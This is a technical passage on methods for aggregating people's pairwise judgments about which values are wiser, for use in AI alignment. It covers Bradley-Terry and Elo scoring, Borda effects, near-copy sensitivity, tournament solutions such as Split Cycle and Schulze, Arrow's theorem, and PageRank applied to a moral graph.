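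A developer can also abuse this diagnosis by dismissing a moral objection as self-interest. In Taylor's discussion of the status of women, the men who opposed equality had something to lose, but they also argued that women were less capable, and experience proved them wrong. Treating the dispute as only a clash of interests would have let them avoid defending that claim.

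## Scoring values with Bradley-Terry and Elo

If the cycle among A, B and C remains after all these checks, the developer needs an aggregation rule. The most common one in AI training gives each value a single score. Scores always produce an order, because three numbers can't form a cycle, but that order contradicts at least one of the majorities.

### Fitting the scores

In the Bradley-Terry model, each value X has a score r(X), and the probability that a judgment favours X over Y is

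P(X over Y) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(Y) − r(X)))

In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that one value is judged wiser than another depends only on the gap between their scores. A gap of 0 gives each value a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring value 73%, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%.

To fit the model, the developer looks for the scores that make the observed judgments most likely. The likelihood is the product of the model's probabilities for the winner of each judgment. Its logarithm is easier to maximise because it is a sum, over all judgments, of ln P(winner over loser).

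In the four-value example, the best scores, shifted to average zero, are 0.531 for B, 0.105 for A, −0.051 for C and −0.585 for D.

| Pair | Judge the first wiser | Bradley-Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 40% |
| B over C | 70% | 64% |
| C over A | 55% | 46% |
| A over D | 55% | 67% |
| B over D | 90% | 75% |
| C over D | 60% | 63% |

B ranks first, although 60 of the 100 people who compared A and B judged A wiser. The model also ranks C and A in the opposite order from the majority. HodgeRank's scores were a poor guide for the same two pairs.

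Elo ratings, which come from chess, approximate this fit one judgment at a time. After each comparison, the winner gains K × (1 − P) points and the loser loses the same number, where P is the winner's probability of winning under the current scores and K is a fixed step size. An upset therefore moves the scores more than an expected win does. Because 1 − P is proportional to the slope of ln P with respect to the winner's score, each update is a small step towards scores that make the latest judgment more likely.

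Elo ratings depend on the order in which the judgments arrive, because later updates partly undo earlier ones. Suppose A and B start with equal ratings, K is 32 points, and A gets 60 of the 100 votes on this pair. If the 60 votes for A all come first, the final ratings give B more than a 90% chance of beating A, and if the 40 votes for B all come first, they give A more than a 90% chance of beating B. A Bradley-Terry fit to this pair alone gives A a 60% chance in either order. Favouring recent results makes sense for chess players, whose strength changes, but a developer who has stored all the votes can fit Bradley-Terry directly.

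Developers usually train reward models with the Bradley-Terry likelihood. A reward model is a language model that scores a chatbot's answers, and developers then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, warn that this second stage can magnify small errors in the scores. In an idealised version of the training, the chatbot's new probability of giving an answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β controls how far the chatbot may move from its original behaviour. If the chatbot starts out acting on A and B equally often and β is 10, the gap of 0.426 between their scores would make it act on B about 70 times as often as on A.

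### Why the scores follow the Borda order

B comes first because it has the highest Borda score. A short proof shows that Bradley-Terry always ranks values in the order of their Borda scores if every pair has the same number of judgments and each value can take whatever score fits best.

Let p(X, Y) be the share of people who judged X wiser than Y, and n the number of judgments per pair. If we raise r(X) slightly, the log-likelihood changes at a rate of n times the sum, over every other value Y, of p(X, Y) − P(X over Y). At the best fit this rate is zero, so for every value X

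sum of p(X, Y) = sum of P(X over Y)

The model's predicted wins for each value thus add up to the number of judgments that value actually won. For A, the actual wins of 60, 45 and 55 and the unrounded predictions of 39.5, 53.9 and 66.6 both total 160.

Adding ½ to both sides, as if X had also tied with itself, turns the right-hand side into f(r(X)), where f(t) is the sum of 1 / (1 + e^(r(Y) − t)) over all values Y, including X. The function f is the same for every value and rises with t, so a value that won a larger total share must have a higher score. The total share is the Borda score times the number of opponents.

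Halpern and colleagues trace the balance between expected and actual wins to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and several others have stated it since, all assuming that the true probabilities follow the model. Anderson and colleagues later stated the result in roughly the form given above, and Siththaranjan and colleagues restated it for reward models.

In the four-value example, the Borda scores are 67% for B, 53% for A, 48% for C and 32% for D. B leads largely because it beat D by 90 to 10, even though nobody would consider choosing D. If A had beaten C by 55 to 45, there would be no cycle and A would be the Condorcet winner, but its Borda score would rise only to 57%, still below B's 67%.

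This isn't necessarily a fault. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the Borda rule favours options that do reasonably well against everything and ranks divisive ones lower. A developer may want that in a chatbot that serves everyone. The usual complaint is that it rewards blandness, and Klingefjord and colleagues had the same objection to lists of popular principles.

The scores don't measure how strongly people feel, either. Suppose everyone sees a gap of 0.51 in favour of X over Y. On the Bradley-Terry curve, about 63% of judgments will favour X. The share is the same if half the people see a gap of 4 in favour of X and the other half see a gap of 1 in favour of Y, although the average gap is then 1.5. No method can tell these two cases apart from the pooled votes on this pair.

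### How often each pair comes up

The Borda result requires equal numbers of judgments per pair. Suppose the developer asks about A and B four times as often as about any other pair, and gets 240 judgments for A and 160 for B. Nobody's opinion has changed, but A now ranks first, with a predicted 52% chance of being judged wiser than B. This happens because the fit has to match each value's total number of wins, and losses to A now make up a larger share of B's comparisons. In this example, A and B tie when their pair comes up exactly three times as often as any other pair, and A leads when it comes up more often than that.

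Leaving pairs out has an even larger effect. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause point out in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that when three options form a cycle, the omitted pair can determine which option the fitted reward ranks first. With the figures for A, B and C, the order is A, B, C if the developer leaves out C against A. Leaving out A against B gives B, C, A, and leaving out B against C gives C, A, B.

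A moral graph can have this problem because its software picks pairs close to each participant's own value, so pairs near popular values probably came up more often in the 2023 trial. The developer can correct for uneven numbers by giving every pair the same total weight. This makes the scores noisier, because a pair with five votes then counts as much as one with a hundred. Weighting also doesn't help with pairs that nobody compared, and with too few comparisons there may be no finite best scores.

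### Near-copies

The Borda score also depends on which other values are in the list. Suppose the pool also contains six near-copies of B, cards that reword it slightly. People judge each copy as they judge B, and split evenly between any two versions. A now has seven opponents that it beats by 60 to 40, so its average share rises from 53% to 58%. Each version of B has six opponents that it ties with, so its average falls from 67% to 56%, which puts A first. With four near-copies, A and B would have tied.

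In this case the copies hurt the value they copied, because they gave an extra advantage to the one value that beats it. Near-copies of D would have helped B. The strict matching criteria in Moral Graph Elicitation would keep such copies in the pool if they differed in even one minor item.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard fit is sensitive to near-copies and propose a weighted version that isn't. Their method represents each option as a point in a space where similar options lie close together. An option's weight is the share of the space nearer to it than to any other option. Each comparison then counts in the likelihood in proportion to the product of the two options' weights.

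They illustrate this with options at three corners of a square, weighted 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy next to the third option gives that pair a combined weight of 0.42 and lowers the other weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The weighted fit ranks options by their weighted average win rate, so splitting one option into two barely changes the result. In the four-value example, B returns to first place if its seven versions together keep a weight of a quarter.

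Procaccia and colleagues also tried both methods on descriptions of Paris. A language model wrote the descriptions and simulated three kinds of people, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The standard fit ranked romance first in the original data, but ranked art first after the researchers added near-copies. The weighted fit gave roughly the same scores both times. The test used a single prompt and simulated people, and the researchers say it doesn't show how common the problem is in practice.

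The developer still has to decide what counts as similar, usually by turning each card into a list of numbers with a language model. That choice affects the result even when there are no copies. A card that resembles no other gets a large weight, so one eccentric value could influence the ranking more than several sensible values that are similar to each other.

### Scores built on shared features

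So far, each value has had its own score parameter. That is feasible for 85 values cards, but a reward model also has to score answers that nobody has compared, so it calculates scores from features that many answers share. Changing the weight of one feature changes the scores of all the answers that share it. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that scores fitted this way can contradict a unanimous judgment.

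A version of their example has three participants and two features, independence and warmth. Card F has 2 units of independence and 1 of warmth, G has 1 of each, and H has 0 of each. Two participants judge by the total of the two features, so they rank the cards F, G, H. The third wants as little independence as possible and ranks them H, G, F. The participants split two to one on every pair, so the best fit puts G halfway between F and H. A weight of about 0.47 on independence and zero on warmth produces this fit.

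Suppose every card has a near-copy. If the copies are close enough to the originals, the weights hardly change. Let H's copy have −0.01 units of independence and 0.02 of warmth. The first two participants judge it wiser than H because its total is 0.01, and the third does too because it has less independence. Although all three agree, the copy's fitted score is about −0.005, which puts it below H.

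The fit makes this mistake because the two cards are so close together that getting their order wrong barely increases the loss. Putting enough weight on warmth to correct it would make the predictions worse for cards that are far apart. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare the process to spending a limited budget, most of which goes to comparisons that are common or that involve large differences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that in the original example, the fit also fails to produce an order that a majority supports on every pair, even though some choice of weights would have produced it.

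Hollender and Kraiczy show that a more flexible formula doesn't guarantee unanimity, which can still fail when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree or comes from a simple neural network of fixed size. They also show that unanimity holds for linear scores in an idealised case where the comparisons cover all directions evenly and the two options are always the same distance apart. This suggests choosing the comparisons more carefully, but a developer can't arrange real values cards to meet these conditions.

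*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) instead requires the fitted weights to satisfy every unanimous judgment. If the majorities form a cycle, one version of the method drops enough majority judgments to break it, using an algorithm that provably never drops a unanimous one.

Unanimity is rare among hundreds of people, but the same mechanism can overturn a 95% majority. This is mainly a danger for developers who train a reward model on answers or on the text of the cards. Someone who only wants to rank a fixed list can avoid it by using free scores, because a value that everyone with a consistent ranking judges wiser than another also has the higher Borda score.

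### Models that keep the cycle

No set of scores can reproduce the table exactly, as HodgeRank's remainder showed. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) explains that the log-odds around any loop would have to add up to zero, but for A, B and C they add up to 1.45.

Dong and colleagues' main result is that richer features can make this problem worse. If a reward model's features can't distinguish A from C, the two count as a single value, which loses to B by 55 to 45 on average. This removes the cycle, but it also loses some real information. Better features recover the information and expose the cycle. When Dong and colleagues fitted scores to people's ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi, the total error was often lowest with a medium number of features.

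A model can represent cycles if it doesn't reduce each value to a single score. One that takes both cards as input together can represent any cycle, but ranking 85 values this way means running it on 3,570 pairs. The general preference model processes each card only once. It gives each value a vector, or list of numbers, and computes a score from two vectors that changes sign when their order is swapped. In the simplest case, each value is a point on a circle, and its score against another value is the sine of the angle between them. If A, B and C are 120 degrees apart, each scores 0.87 against the next one around the circle, which the Bradley-Terry curve converts to a 70% chance of being judged wiser.

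D can't be placed on this circle, because the values that beat it would all have to lie on the half of the circle ahead of it, and three values in a cycle never fit into one half. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves the corresponding result for a value that beats everything in a cycle. Such a value requires vectors with at least four numbers, and for vectors of any fixed length, there is some cycle to which it can't be added.

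They solve this by adding the two kinds of model together. Each value gets an ordinary score, which can place it above or below a whole cycle, and a vector for the cyclic part. This resembles HodgeRank's split, except that a language model learns both parts and can apply them to new text.

Huang and colleagues tested the combined model on artificial data in which one answer beat three others that formed a cycle. It learned the pattern faster and more accurately than the general preference model with four-number vectors. They also compared the models on RewardBench 2, where a reward model has to pick the best of four answers. With a small base model, Bradley-Terry averaged 55.9%, the general preference model 56.4% and the combined model 57.6%. With a larger one, the figures were 70.1%, 70.1% and 71.0%.

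These gains are small, and picking the best of four answers is a weak test of cycles. The two parts also weren't cleanly separated. In theory the vectors should average to zero, but in one trained model they didn't, and the authors acknowledge that the cyclic part may have picked up some of the ordinary ranking. A developer shouldn't read the cyclic part as a direct measure of how cyclical people's judgments are.

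These models predict comparisons, including circular ones, but the predictions don't determine which value to choose. The developer still has to apply another rule to them or let the chatbot choose at random among the leading values.

### Mixtures of several orders

The mixture test only checks whether some blend of consistent orders could explain the votes. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, estimate the blend itself. Each judgment comes from one of several components, and component k has its own scores and a share π(k) of the judgments. Within a component, the judgment is a coin flip with probability α(k) and otherwise follows Bradley-Terry:

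P(X over Y) = sum over k of π(k) × [α(k)/2 + (1 − α(k)) × P_k(X over Y)]

The researchers tested seven language models on two factual tasks, on jokes, and on dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a runaway car should hit. They hid all the judgments on a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the remaining judgments. In most cases the mixture predicted at least as well as a single set of scores, and it helped most on the moral dilemmas and on a difficult task about radioactive half-lives.

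Human answers to the Moral Machine split into three components. The first, with 59% of the judgments, favored saving children and pregnant women. The second, with 26%, favored saving doctors, executives and other high-status people at the expense of children and pregnant women. The remaining 15% had no simple description. A single ranking would have hidden the second component.

But a component can reflect confusion about a single item rather than a moral outlook. In one model's judgments about city populations, Denver came third in two components and forty-first in the main one. Chawla and colleagues also found that their method reliably recovered up to four components in simulations but did worse with five. They have no independent evidence that the components are real.

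Very different mixtures of rankings can produce the same pooled votes. Of the 100 people behind the earlier four-value table, 30 rank A, B and C in that order. But another group of 100, with 45 people ranking these values ABC, 25 BCA, 15 CAB and 15 CBA, would produce the same votes on them. To tell such mixtures apart, the developer has to know which judgments came from the same person. Halpern and colleagues describe work on reward models showing that one comparison per person isn't enough for this, but that two can be under fairly mild conditions. The 2023 trial collected three per person, so a developer could try this on similar data.

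### When a single score is good enough

Single scores work well when people mostly agree and their errors are random. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained eight reward models on 26 million comparisons using only the Bradley-Terry likelihood. The best one beat every other open reward model of the time on all seven benchmarks, including models almost nine times its size. They credit the quality and quantity of the data. They also found that, among earlier models built on the same base, versions with a modified training objective did worse on average than the original. However, many of the benchmark questions concern correctness or safety, where majority judgments are less likely to form cycles than on contested values.

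For a moral graph, the developer can check the scores by comparing the fitted prediction with the actual vote on every pair. The scores are a convenient summary if no majority contradicts the prediction by more than sampling error, the pairs have equal weight, and near-copies don't distort the list. B, C and D pass this check because the model orders all three pairs correctly, although it understates B's lead over D.

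The scores are also reasonable for a developer who wants the value that does best on average. That value is B, and the developer could defend it as broadly acceptable. But calling B the value that people judge wisest would be misleading, and the developer should publish the 60 to 40 vote for A alongside the scores. A developer who thinks such a vote should count for more than B's large win over D needs a rule based on the majority in each comparison.

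## Choosing by majority comparisons: tournament solutions and discarding weak majorities

A developer who doesn't want B's large win over D to determine the choice between A and B can start from the winner of each pairwise comparison instead of from scores. Some of these rules use only the direction of each majority, so 51 to 49 counts the same as 90 to 10, while others also use its size.

### Using only who beats whom

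If every pair has a winner, the results look like those of a sports tournament in which everyone plays everyone else once. A tournament solution is a rule that takes these wins and losses and returns one or more winning values.

Such a rule has to handle any pattern of wins, because a group can produce any pattern even when each person ranks the values consistently. Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein, in *Tournament Solutions*, show this with a construction by McGarvey that uses two people per pair. To create a majority for X over Y, the first person ranks X, then Y, then the other values in some order. The second person ranks the other values in the opposite order, then X, then Y. The two agree that X is wiser than Y and cancel out on every other pair. 85 values form 3,570 pairs, so 7,140 people are enough to produce any pattern.

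The simplest tournament solution is the Copeland set, which contains the values with the most wins. In the four-value example, A, B and C have two wins each and D has none, so the set is A, B and C.

The top cycle, also known as the Smith set, is the smallest group of values whose members all beat every value outside the group. Here it consists of A, B and C, because all three beat D and each loses to one of the other two, so no smaller group meets the definition.

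The uncovered set is more demanding. It contains every value that no other value covers, where one value covers another if it beats that value and everything that value beats. A, B and C each cover D, which beats nothing. None of those three covers another. For example, A beats B but doesn't cover it, because B beats C and A doesn't. The uncovered set is therefore again A, B and C.

The Banks set contains the top value of every group that has no cycle and can't be enlarged without creating one. Three such groups are A, B and D, with A at the top; B, C and D, with B at the top; and C, A and D, with C at the top.

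The bipartisan set is defined by a game in which two players each secretly name a value, and a player scores a point if their value beats the other's. The best strategy is to choose at random, with a set probability for each value. These probabilities are unique when there are no ties. The bipartisan set consists of the values with a probability above zero. In the example, the best strategy is to name A, B and C a third of the time each, and never D.

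All five rules return the same three values. If we rename A as B, B as C, and C as A, the pattern of wins stays the same, so a rule that uses only this pattern and treats all values alike can't separate the three.

The rules can disagree when the pattern is less symmetrical. A's lead over D is only 55 to 45, which sampling error could easily reverse.

| Rule | Winners in the example | Winners if D had beaten A by 55 to 45 |
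|---|---|---|
| Copeland set | A, B, C | B, C |
| Top cycle | A, B, C | A, B, C, D |
| Uncovered set | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Banks set | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Bipartisan set | A, B, C | A, B, C |

With that one vote reversed, the top cycle includes D again, even though C beats D and also beats A, the only value D beats. The Copeland set excludes both A and D, but its result depends on those excluded values. If the developer deleted them and applied the rule again, B would win alone, because B beats C.

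A rule is stable if adding or removing values it doesn't select never changes its result. Brandt, Seedig and colleagues (2020) prove in *On the Structure of Stable Tournament Solutions* that no stable tournament solution is more selective than the bipartisan set. To get a shorter list using only the direction of each majority, a developer has to use a rule whose result can depend on the values it rejects.

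### How the sets nest, and why they can be large

The uncovered set always lies inside the top cycle, and the Copeland, Banks and bipartisan sets all lie inside the uncovered set. To see why this holds for the Copeland and Banks sets, suppose Y covers X. Then Y has every win that X has, plus a win over X, so X can't have the most wins. X can't be at the top of a finished Banks group either, because Y beats everything in that group and could join it above X.

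The Banks set and the bipartisan set both lie inside the uncovered set, but they can have no alternatives in common. Brandt and Grundbacher (2023), in *The Banks Set and the Bipartisan Set May Be Disjoint*, built a tournament of 36 alternatives in which nine form the bipartisan set and the other 27 form the Banks set. This settled a question open since 1995. They constructed the example by hand, and it does not show how often this happens in practice.

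A more practical problem is that some of these rules exclude very few values. Suppose the arrows among 85 values point in random directions. Y covers X if Y beats X and no third value both loses to X and beats Y. Each of the other 83 values has a one in four chance of doing both, so the chance that none does is about 1 in 23 billion. Across all 3,570 pairs, the chance that the uncovered set leaves out even one value is less than one in a million.

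An underlying order may not narrow the uncovered set much. Suppose the 85 values have a true order and the lower value in each pair wins 10% of the time. A value in the middle of the order would still be in the uncovered set more than 85% of the time.

Saile and Suksompong (2018) prove in *Robust Bounds on Choosing from Large Tournaments* that the top cycle and the uncovered set of a large enough tournament will almost certainly contain every alternative, provided no comparison is too close to certain. Each arrow can have its own probability. Their main model assumes that the arrows are independent, which is unrealistic for a moral graph because one group's outlook affects many arrows at once. They also describe earlier experiments in which most tournament solutions were much more selective on realistic data.

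Developers may use the Copeland rule without realising it. As Halpern and colleagues explain, many alignment projects reduce the votes on each pair to a single majority label before fitting a reward model. A Bradley-Terry fit to those labels ranks the options by number of wins. In the four-value example, this would erase B's lead and give A, B and C equal scores.

### Using the size of the majorities

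*Weighted tournament solutions*, by Fischer, Hudry and Niedermeier, describes rules that use the margin of each majority comparison as well as its direction. Four rules of this kind choose A in the example, by different methods.

Kemeny's rule picks the order that overrules the fewest individual judgments. The order A, B, C, D overrules 220 of the 600 judgments. The order B, C, A, D overrules 230, and the Bradley-Terry order, B, A, C, D, overrules 240. Slater's rule ignores margins and reverses as few arrows as possible. Reversing any one arrow of the cycle is enough, so Slater's rule leaves A, B and C tied.

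Ranked pairs starts with the largest majority and works down, accepting each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted. It accepts B over D, B over C, A over B, C over D and A over D. It rejects C over A, which would complete the cycle, so the final order is A, B, C, D.

Schulze's rule, also known as beat path, compares chains of majorities. A chain is as strong as its smallest margin. C beats A directly by 10 points, but the chain from A through B to C has margins of 20 and 40, so its strength is 20 and A ranks ahead of C. The chain from B through C to A has a strength of 10, which is less than A's direct margin of 20 over B, so A also ranks ahead of B and wins.

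In *Split Cycle*, Holliday and Pacuit (2020) propose a rule that people can apply by hand when there are few cycles. People first find the smallest majority in each cycle, and discard these majorities only after checking all the cycles. The remaining majorities count as defeats, and any undefeated value is a winner.

The four-value example has one cycle, and its smallest majority is C over A, so the rule discards that majority. A is then undefeated, while B still loses to A, C loses to B, and D loses to all three other values.

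If D had beaten A by 55 to 45, there would be three overlapping cycles. The smallest majority would be C over A in the cycle A, B, C, and D over A in both the cycle A, B, D and the four-way cycle A, B, C, D. Split Cycle would discard both majorities, and A would still win, even though the same narrow vote changed the Copeland set and the top cycle.

Split Cycle always leaves at least one winner. If every value were defeated, we could trace the defeats back from value to value until we reached one we had already visited. Those defeats would form a cycle, which is impossible because Split Cycle discards the smallest majority in every cycle. It can also leave several winners. In the example of Maya, Omar and Tess, the three majorities are equal, so Split Cycle discards all of them and the three values tie.

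When Split Cycle has a single winner, ranked pairs and Schulze's rule choose the same one. When it has several, they may choose fewer. Holliday and Pacuit think these rules are sometimes decisive for bad reasons. In one of their examples, candidate d beats candidate a by 2 votes, but a beats f, f beats e, and e beats d, each by 4. Schulze's rule eliminates d because the chain from a to d is stronger than d's direct win over a. It would be hard to explain to d's supporters why d lost to a candidate it had beaten. Split Cycle keeps d, but it also keeps four of the other five candidates.

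Their other objection matters more for a moral graph, where each interview can add a new card. Suppose A is a winner and the new card loses to A. Holliday and Pacuit argue that A should remain a winner, and prove that it always does under Split Cycle. Ranked pairs and Schulze's rule don't guarantee this. In simulated elections with seven candidates, Schulze's rule sometimes left fewer winners than Split Cycle. In more than half of those cases, adding a candidate had removed a winner who beat that candidate.

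This guarantee leads to more ties under Split Cycle, but the increase seems small. Holliday and Pacuit simulated elections with 30 candidates, random rankings and a very large number of voters. Split Cycle left 1.6 winners on average and the Copeland rule 1.3, compared with 6.8 for the uncovered set and 22.9 for the top cycle.

### Whether A or B is the better answer

The case for A is that it loses only one comparison, and by the smallest majority in the cycle. Choosing A overrules the 55 people who judged C wiser than A, while choosing B overrules the 60 who judged A wiser than B. If D were deleted, A would still win under all four of these rules, whereas the Borda scores of A and B would be much closer, at 52.5% and 55%.

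But the difference between 55 and 60 people is small. If more than 60 people had judged C wiser than A, A's majority over B would have been the smallest, and Split Cycle would have chosen B. When the votes are resampled with their standard errors, A wins in about three quarters of draws and B in nearly all the rest. B has a higher Borda score than A in more than 99% of draws. So B's higher Borda score is much more certain than A's Split Cycle win, though the two results address different questions.

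The disagreement is about whether the comparisons with D are evidence of how A compares with B. B beats D by 90 to 10, while A beats D by only 55 to 45. If wisdom were a single quantity that people perceive with some error, these margins would be good evidence that B is wiser than A. But if D has a particular fault that B avoids and A partly shares, the margins show only that people noticed the fault. People could still be right that someone with A no longer needs B.

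For a moral graph, A seems the better answer, because each arrow is a claim about two particular values and the definition of "wiser" doesn't imply a common scale. A developer who mainly wants a chatbot that few people object to has a reason to choose B. In either case, more votes would be worth collecting before relying on A. If the true shares are 60% for A over B and 55% for C over A, it takes about 1,500 judgments on each pair to have an 80% chance of telling which majority is larger.

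### Discarding the whole cycle

In the 2023 trial, Klingefjord and colleagues ignored every arrow in the one cycle they found. In the four-value example, the same approach discards 70 points of margin, including B's clear lead over C, and leaves A, B and C tied. Split Cycle breaks the example's cycle by discarding only 10 points.

When every pair has a majority, ignoring all cycles by deleting every arrow that belongs to one gives the same winners as the top cycle. An arrow belongs to a cycle if we can follow other arrows from its head back to its tail. The remaining arrows run between separate groups, and the values with nothing above them are the members of the top cycle. Deleting these arrows did little harm in the trial, where the cycle was small, but in a large graph with many comparisons it could leave most of the values tied, as in the simulations with 30 candidates.

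The team had good reason to be cautious. With at most fifteen votes per arrow on average, a 10 to 5 majority could easily become smaller than a 9 to 6 majority in a new sample. Split Cycle would then choose a winner largely by chance, while a tie would at least show that the data were inconclusive.

One compromise is to discard the smallest majority in each cycle, along with any others that aren't clearly larger. In the four-value example, the majorities for C over A and A over B are too close in size to tell which is smaller, so both would be discarded. B over C, which is 15 points above the smallest share, would stay. A and B would then tie for first place, ahead of C. This fits the evidence better than a three-way tie, and more votes on the two discarded pairs could settle the rest of the order.

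### Comparing the rules

A developer might want four things from a rule. If there is a Condorcet winner, it should be the only winner. Adding near-copies of a value shouldn't change which other values win, or whether some version of the copied value wins. The rule should be monotonic, meaning that extra votes for a winner never make it lose. A computer should be able to apply the rule to 85 values.

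| Rule | Respects a Condorcet winner | Near-copies harmless | Monotonic | Computable for 85 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland set | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Top cycle | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uncovered set | Yes | Yes, if no pairs tie | Yes | Yes |
| Banks set | Yes | Yes | Yes | One member easily, the full set not always |
| Bipartisan set | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kemeny | Yes | No | Yes | Not always |
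| Ranked pairs | Yes | Yes, with care over ties | Yes | Yes, with a fixed tie-break |
| Schulze | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Split Cycle | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Copeland rule fails when someone adds a single near-copy. Suppose the addition is a rewording of B that people judge exactly as they judge B, and that a tie counts as half a win. A now beats both versions of B and D, for three wins. Each version of B has two and a half, and C has two. A wins alone, although nobody has changed their mind. Similarly, a near-copy of A makes C the winner and a near-copy of C makes B the winner, so anyone who can add a card can choose which of the three wins.

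Kemeny's rule fails when two near-copies of C are added, because the winner changes from A to B. Putting A first now overrules the 10-point majority for C over A three times, once for each version of C, for a total of 30 points. Ranking B first, then the three versions of C, then A overrules only the 20-point majority for A over B.

Split Cycle's monotonicity has a short proof. Suppose A wins although a majority judges C wiser than A. Then that majority must be the smallest, or tied for the smallest, in some cycle. If some people now switch their judgments in A's favour, the majority for C over A shrinks or disappears. The cycle's other majorities stay the same if they don't involve A, and can't shrink if they favour A. So if the majority for C over A still exists, it is still the smallest in that cycle, and C can't defeat A.

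The guarantees about near-copies apply only to exact clones, meaning cards that people always rank next to each other. A real rewording may do slightly better or worse than the original. If a rewording of A gained six votes against C, it would beat B, C and D.

A program can apply Split Cycle or Schulze's rule to 85 values almost instantly, using a standard method for finding the strongest chains. Kemeny's rule is harder to compute because 85 values have about 10^128 possible orders, and no known method handles every case quickly. It would still be practical for a graph with a few small cycles, since the program only has to search for the best order within each cycle. Ranked pairs needs a tie-break because many of the 3,570 pairs will have equal margins. With 100 decisive judgments per pair, only 51 margins are possible.

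### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Every rule described so far either leaves ties or allows votes on other values to affect how two values compare. Some cost of this kind is unavoidable, as the economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950. Arrow's theorem is about rules that turn people's rankings of three or more values into a group ranking, whatever those individual rankings are. It states that no such rule can meet all three of these conditions:

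- If everyone ranks X above Y, the group ranks X above Y.
- The group's order of X and Y depends only on how each person orders those two, a condition known as independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- No one person's ranking always prevails, whatever the others think.

The reason is easiest to see if the rule must also treat all people and all values equally. With only two values, May's theorem then leaves majority rule as the only reasonable choice. Independence means the group has to decide each pair as if no other values existed, so it has to follow the majority on every pair. But the majorities of Maya, Omar and Tess form a cycle, so they don't give a ranking. Arrow showed that dropping equal treatment doesn't help unless one person becomes a dictator.

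For a moral graph, this means no voting rule can always produce a full ranking of the values while deciding each arrow separately. Collecting more votes won't help, because the theorem holds even when the rule has everyone's complete ranking. Drawing every arrow by majority satisfies all three conditions but can produce a cycle. Kemeny's rule, ranked pairs and Schulze's rule avoid cycles by giving up independence. In the four-value example they rank A above C, but if everyone had put B last, they would have ranked C above A, even though nobody had changed their judgment of A and C.

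Split Cycle gives up both independence and the full ranking. In the example, neither A nor C defeats the other, but C would defeat A if everyone ranked B last. Split Cycle does meet a weaker condition. If nobody changes how they compare two values, changes in their other comparisons can cancel a defeat between the two but never reverse it. Holliday and Pacuit point out that a rule producing full rankings can meet even this weaker condition only by giving one person a veto, so that the group can never rank Y above X when that person prefers X.

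Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out following the majorities whenever they form an order, and it applies only to rules whose input is people's rankings. In an appendix, Klingefjord and colleagues quote the economist Amartya Sen's view that the lesson of Arrow's result is to base social choices on more information. A moral graph could use people's reasons for finding one value wiser, for instance by giving less weight to a judgment when the people who made it say they had a different situation in mind. The theorem wouldn't apply to such a rule, but the paper doesn't provide one.

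## Ranking values by PageRank and other centrality measures

Klingefjord and colleagues ranked the values in their moral graph with PageRank instead of a voting rule. PageRank is a centrality measure, a method that scores each point in a network by how arrows connect it to the other points. It suits web pages, but a link from one page to another differs from a judgment that one value is wiser than another, and this difference affects which value ranks first.

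### A walk towards wiser values

*The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998) compares PageRank to a web surfer who clicks on links at random. In a moral graph, the surfer becomes a walker who follows random arrows from each value to one judged wiser. A value's score is the share of time the walker spends on it in the long run.

At each step the walker follows an arrow with probability d, called the damping factor and usually set to 0.85. Otherwise, the walker jumps to a value picked at random from the whole graph. *Let There Be Claws* (2026), a study of AI agents on a social network, gives the full formula. In the terms used here, with N values, it is

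PR(X) = (1 − d)/N + d × [sum over Y of PR(Y) × w(Y, X)/w(Y) + S/N]

Here w(Y, X) is the weight of the arrow from Y to X, w(Y) is the total weight of the arrows leaving Y, and S is the combined score of all values with no outgoing arrows. If the arrows are unweighted, each value splits the score it passes on equally among the values judged wiser than it.

The formula determines how much an indirect vote counts. Suppose the only arrows run from Y to X and from X to Z. No arrow leads to Y, so Y gets only the baseline score that every value receives from random jumps. X gets 1 + 0.85 = 1.85 times the baseline, and Z gets 1 + 0.85 × 1.85 = 2.57 times. Without the judgment about X and Y, Z would get only 1.85 times. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling a unique job by asking everyone for the best person they know and following the referrals. They say a vote would pick the average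 candidate instead.

### Values that no arrow leaves

A random walk on a moral graph reaches a dead end at any value that no other was judged wiser than, and these are the values the developer most wants to find. *A complex networks approach to ranking professional Snooker players* (2020) notes that such dead ends in a network of matches are undefeated players, and that its data contained none.

The S/N term in the formula moves a walker at a dead end to a random value. *Ranking in evolving complex networks* (2017) describes other treatments, such as deleting the dead ends, which hardly changes the order of the remaining nodes. In a moral graph, deleting them would remove the winning values, because a dead end is a value that no other value was judged wiser than.

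A developer could also add an arrow from each dead end to itself. According to *The Power of Local Information in PageRank* (2016), this multiplies the dead end's score by 1/(1 − d), which is 6.67 when d is 0.85. If the developer drops the narrow majority for C over A from the four-value example, no arrow leaves A. A, B, C and D then score 0.41, 0.30, 0.16 and 0.13 under the standard treatment, and 0.83, 0.09, 0.05 and 0.04 with the self-arrow.

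The order is the same, but the two treatments would rank an added value E differently if nobody had compared it with anything. No arrow leaves E either. Under the standard treatment, E gets the baseline score and ties with D for last place. With self-arrows, E gets 6.67 times the baseline and comes second, ahead of B at 2.37, because it has no comparisons.

### The evidence from "Informed Autonomy"

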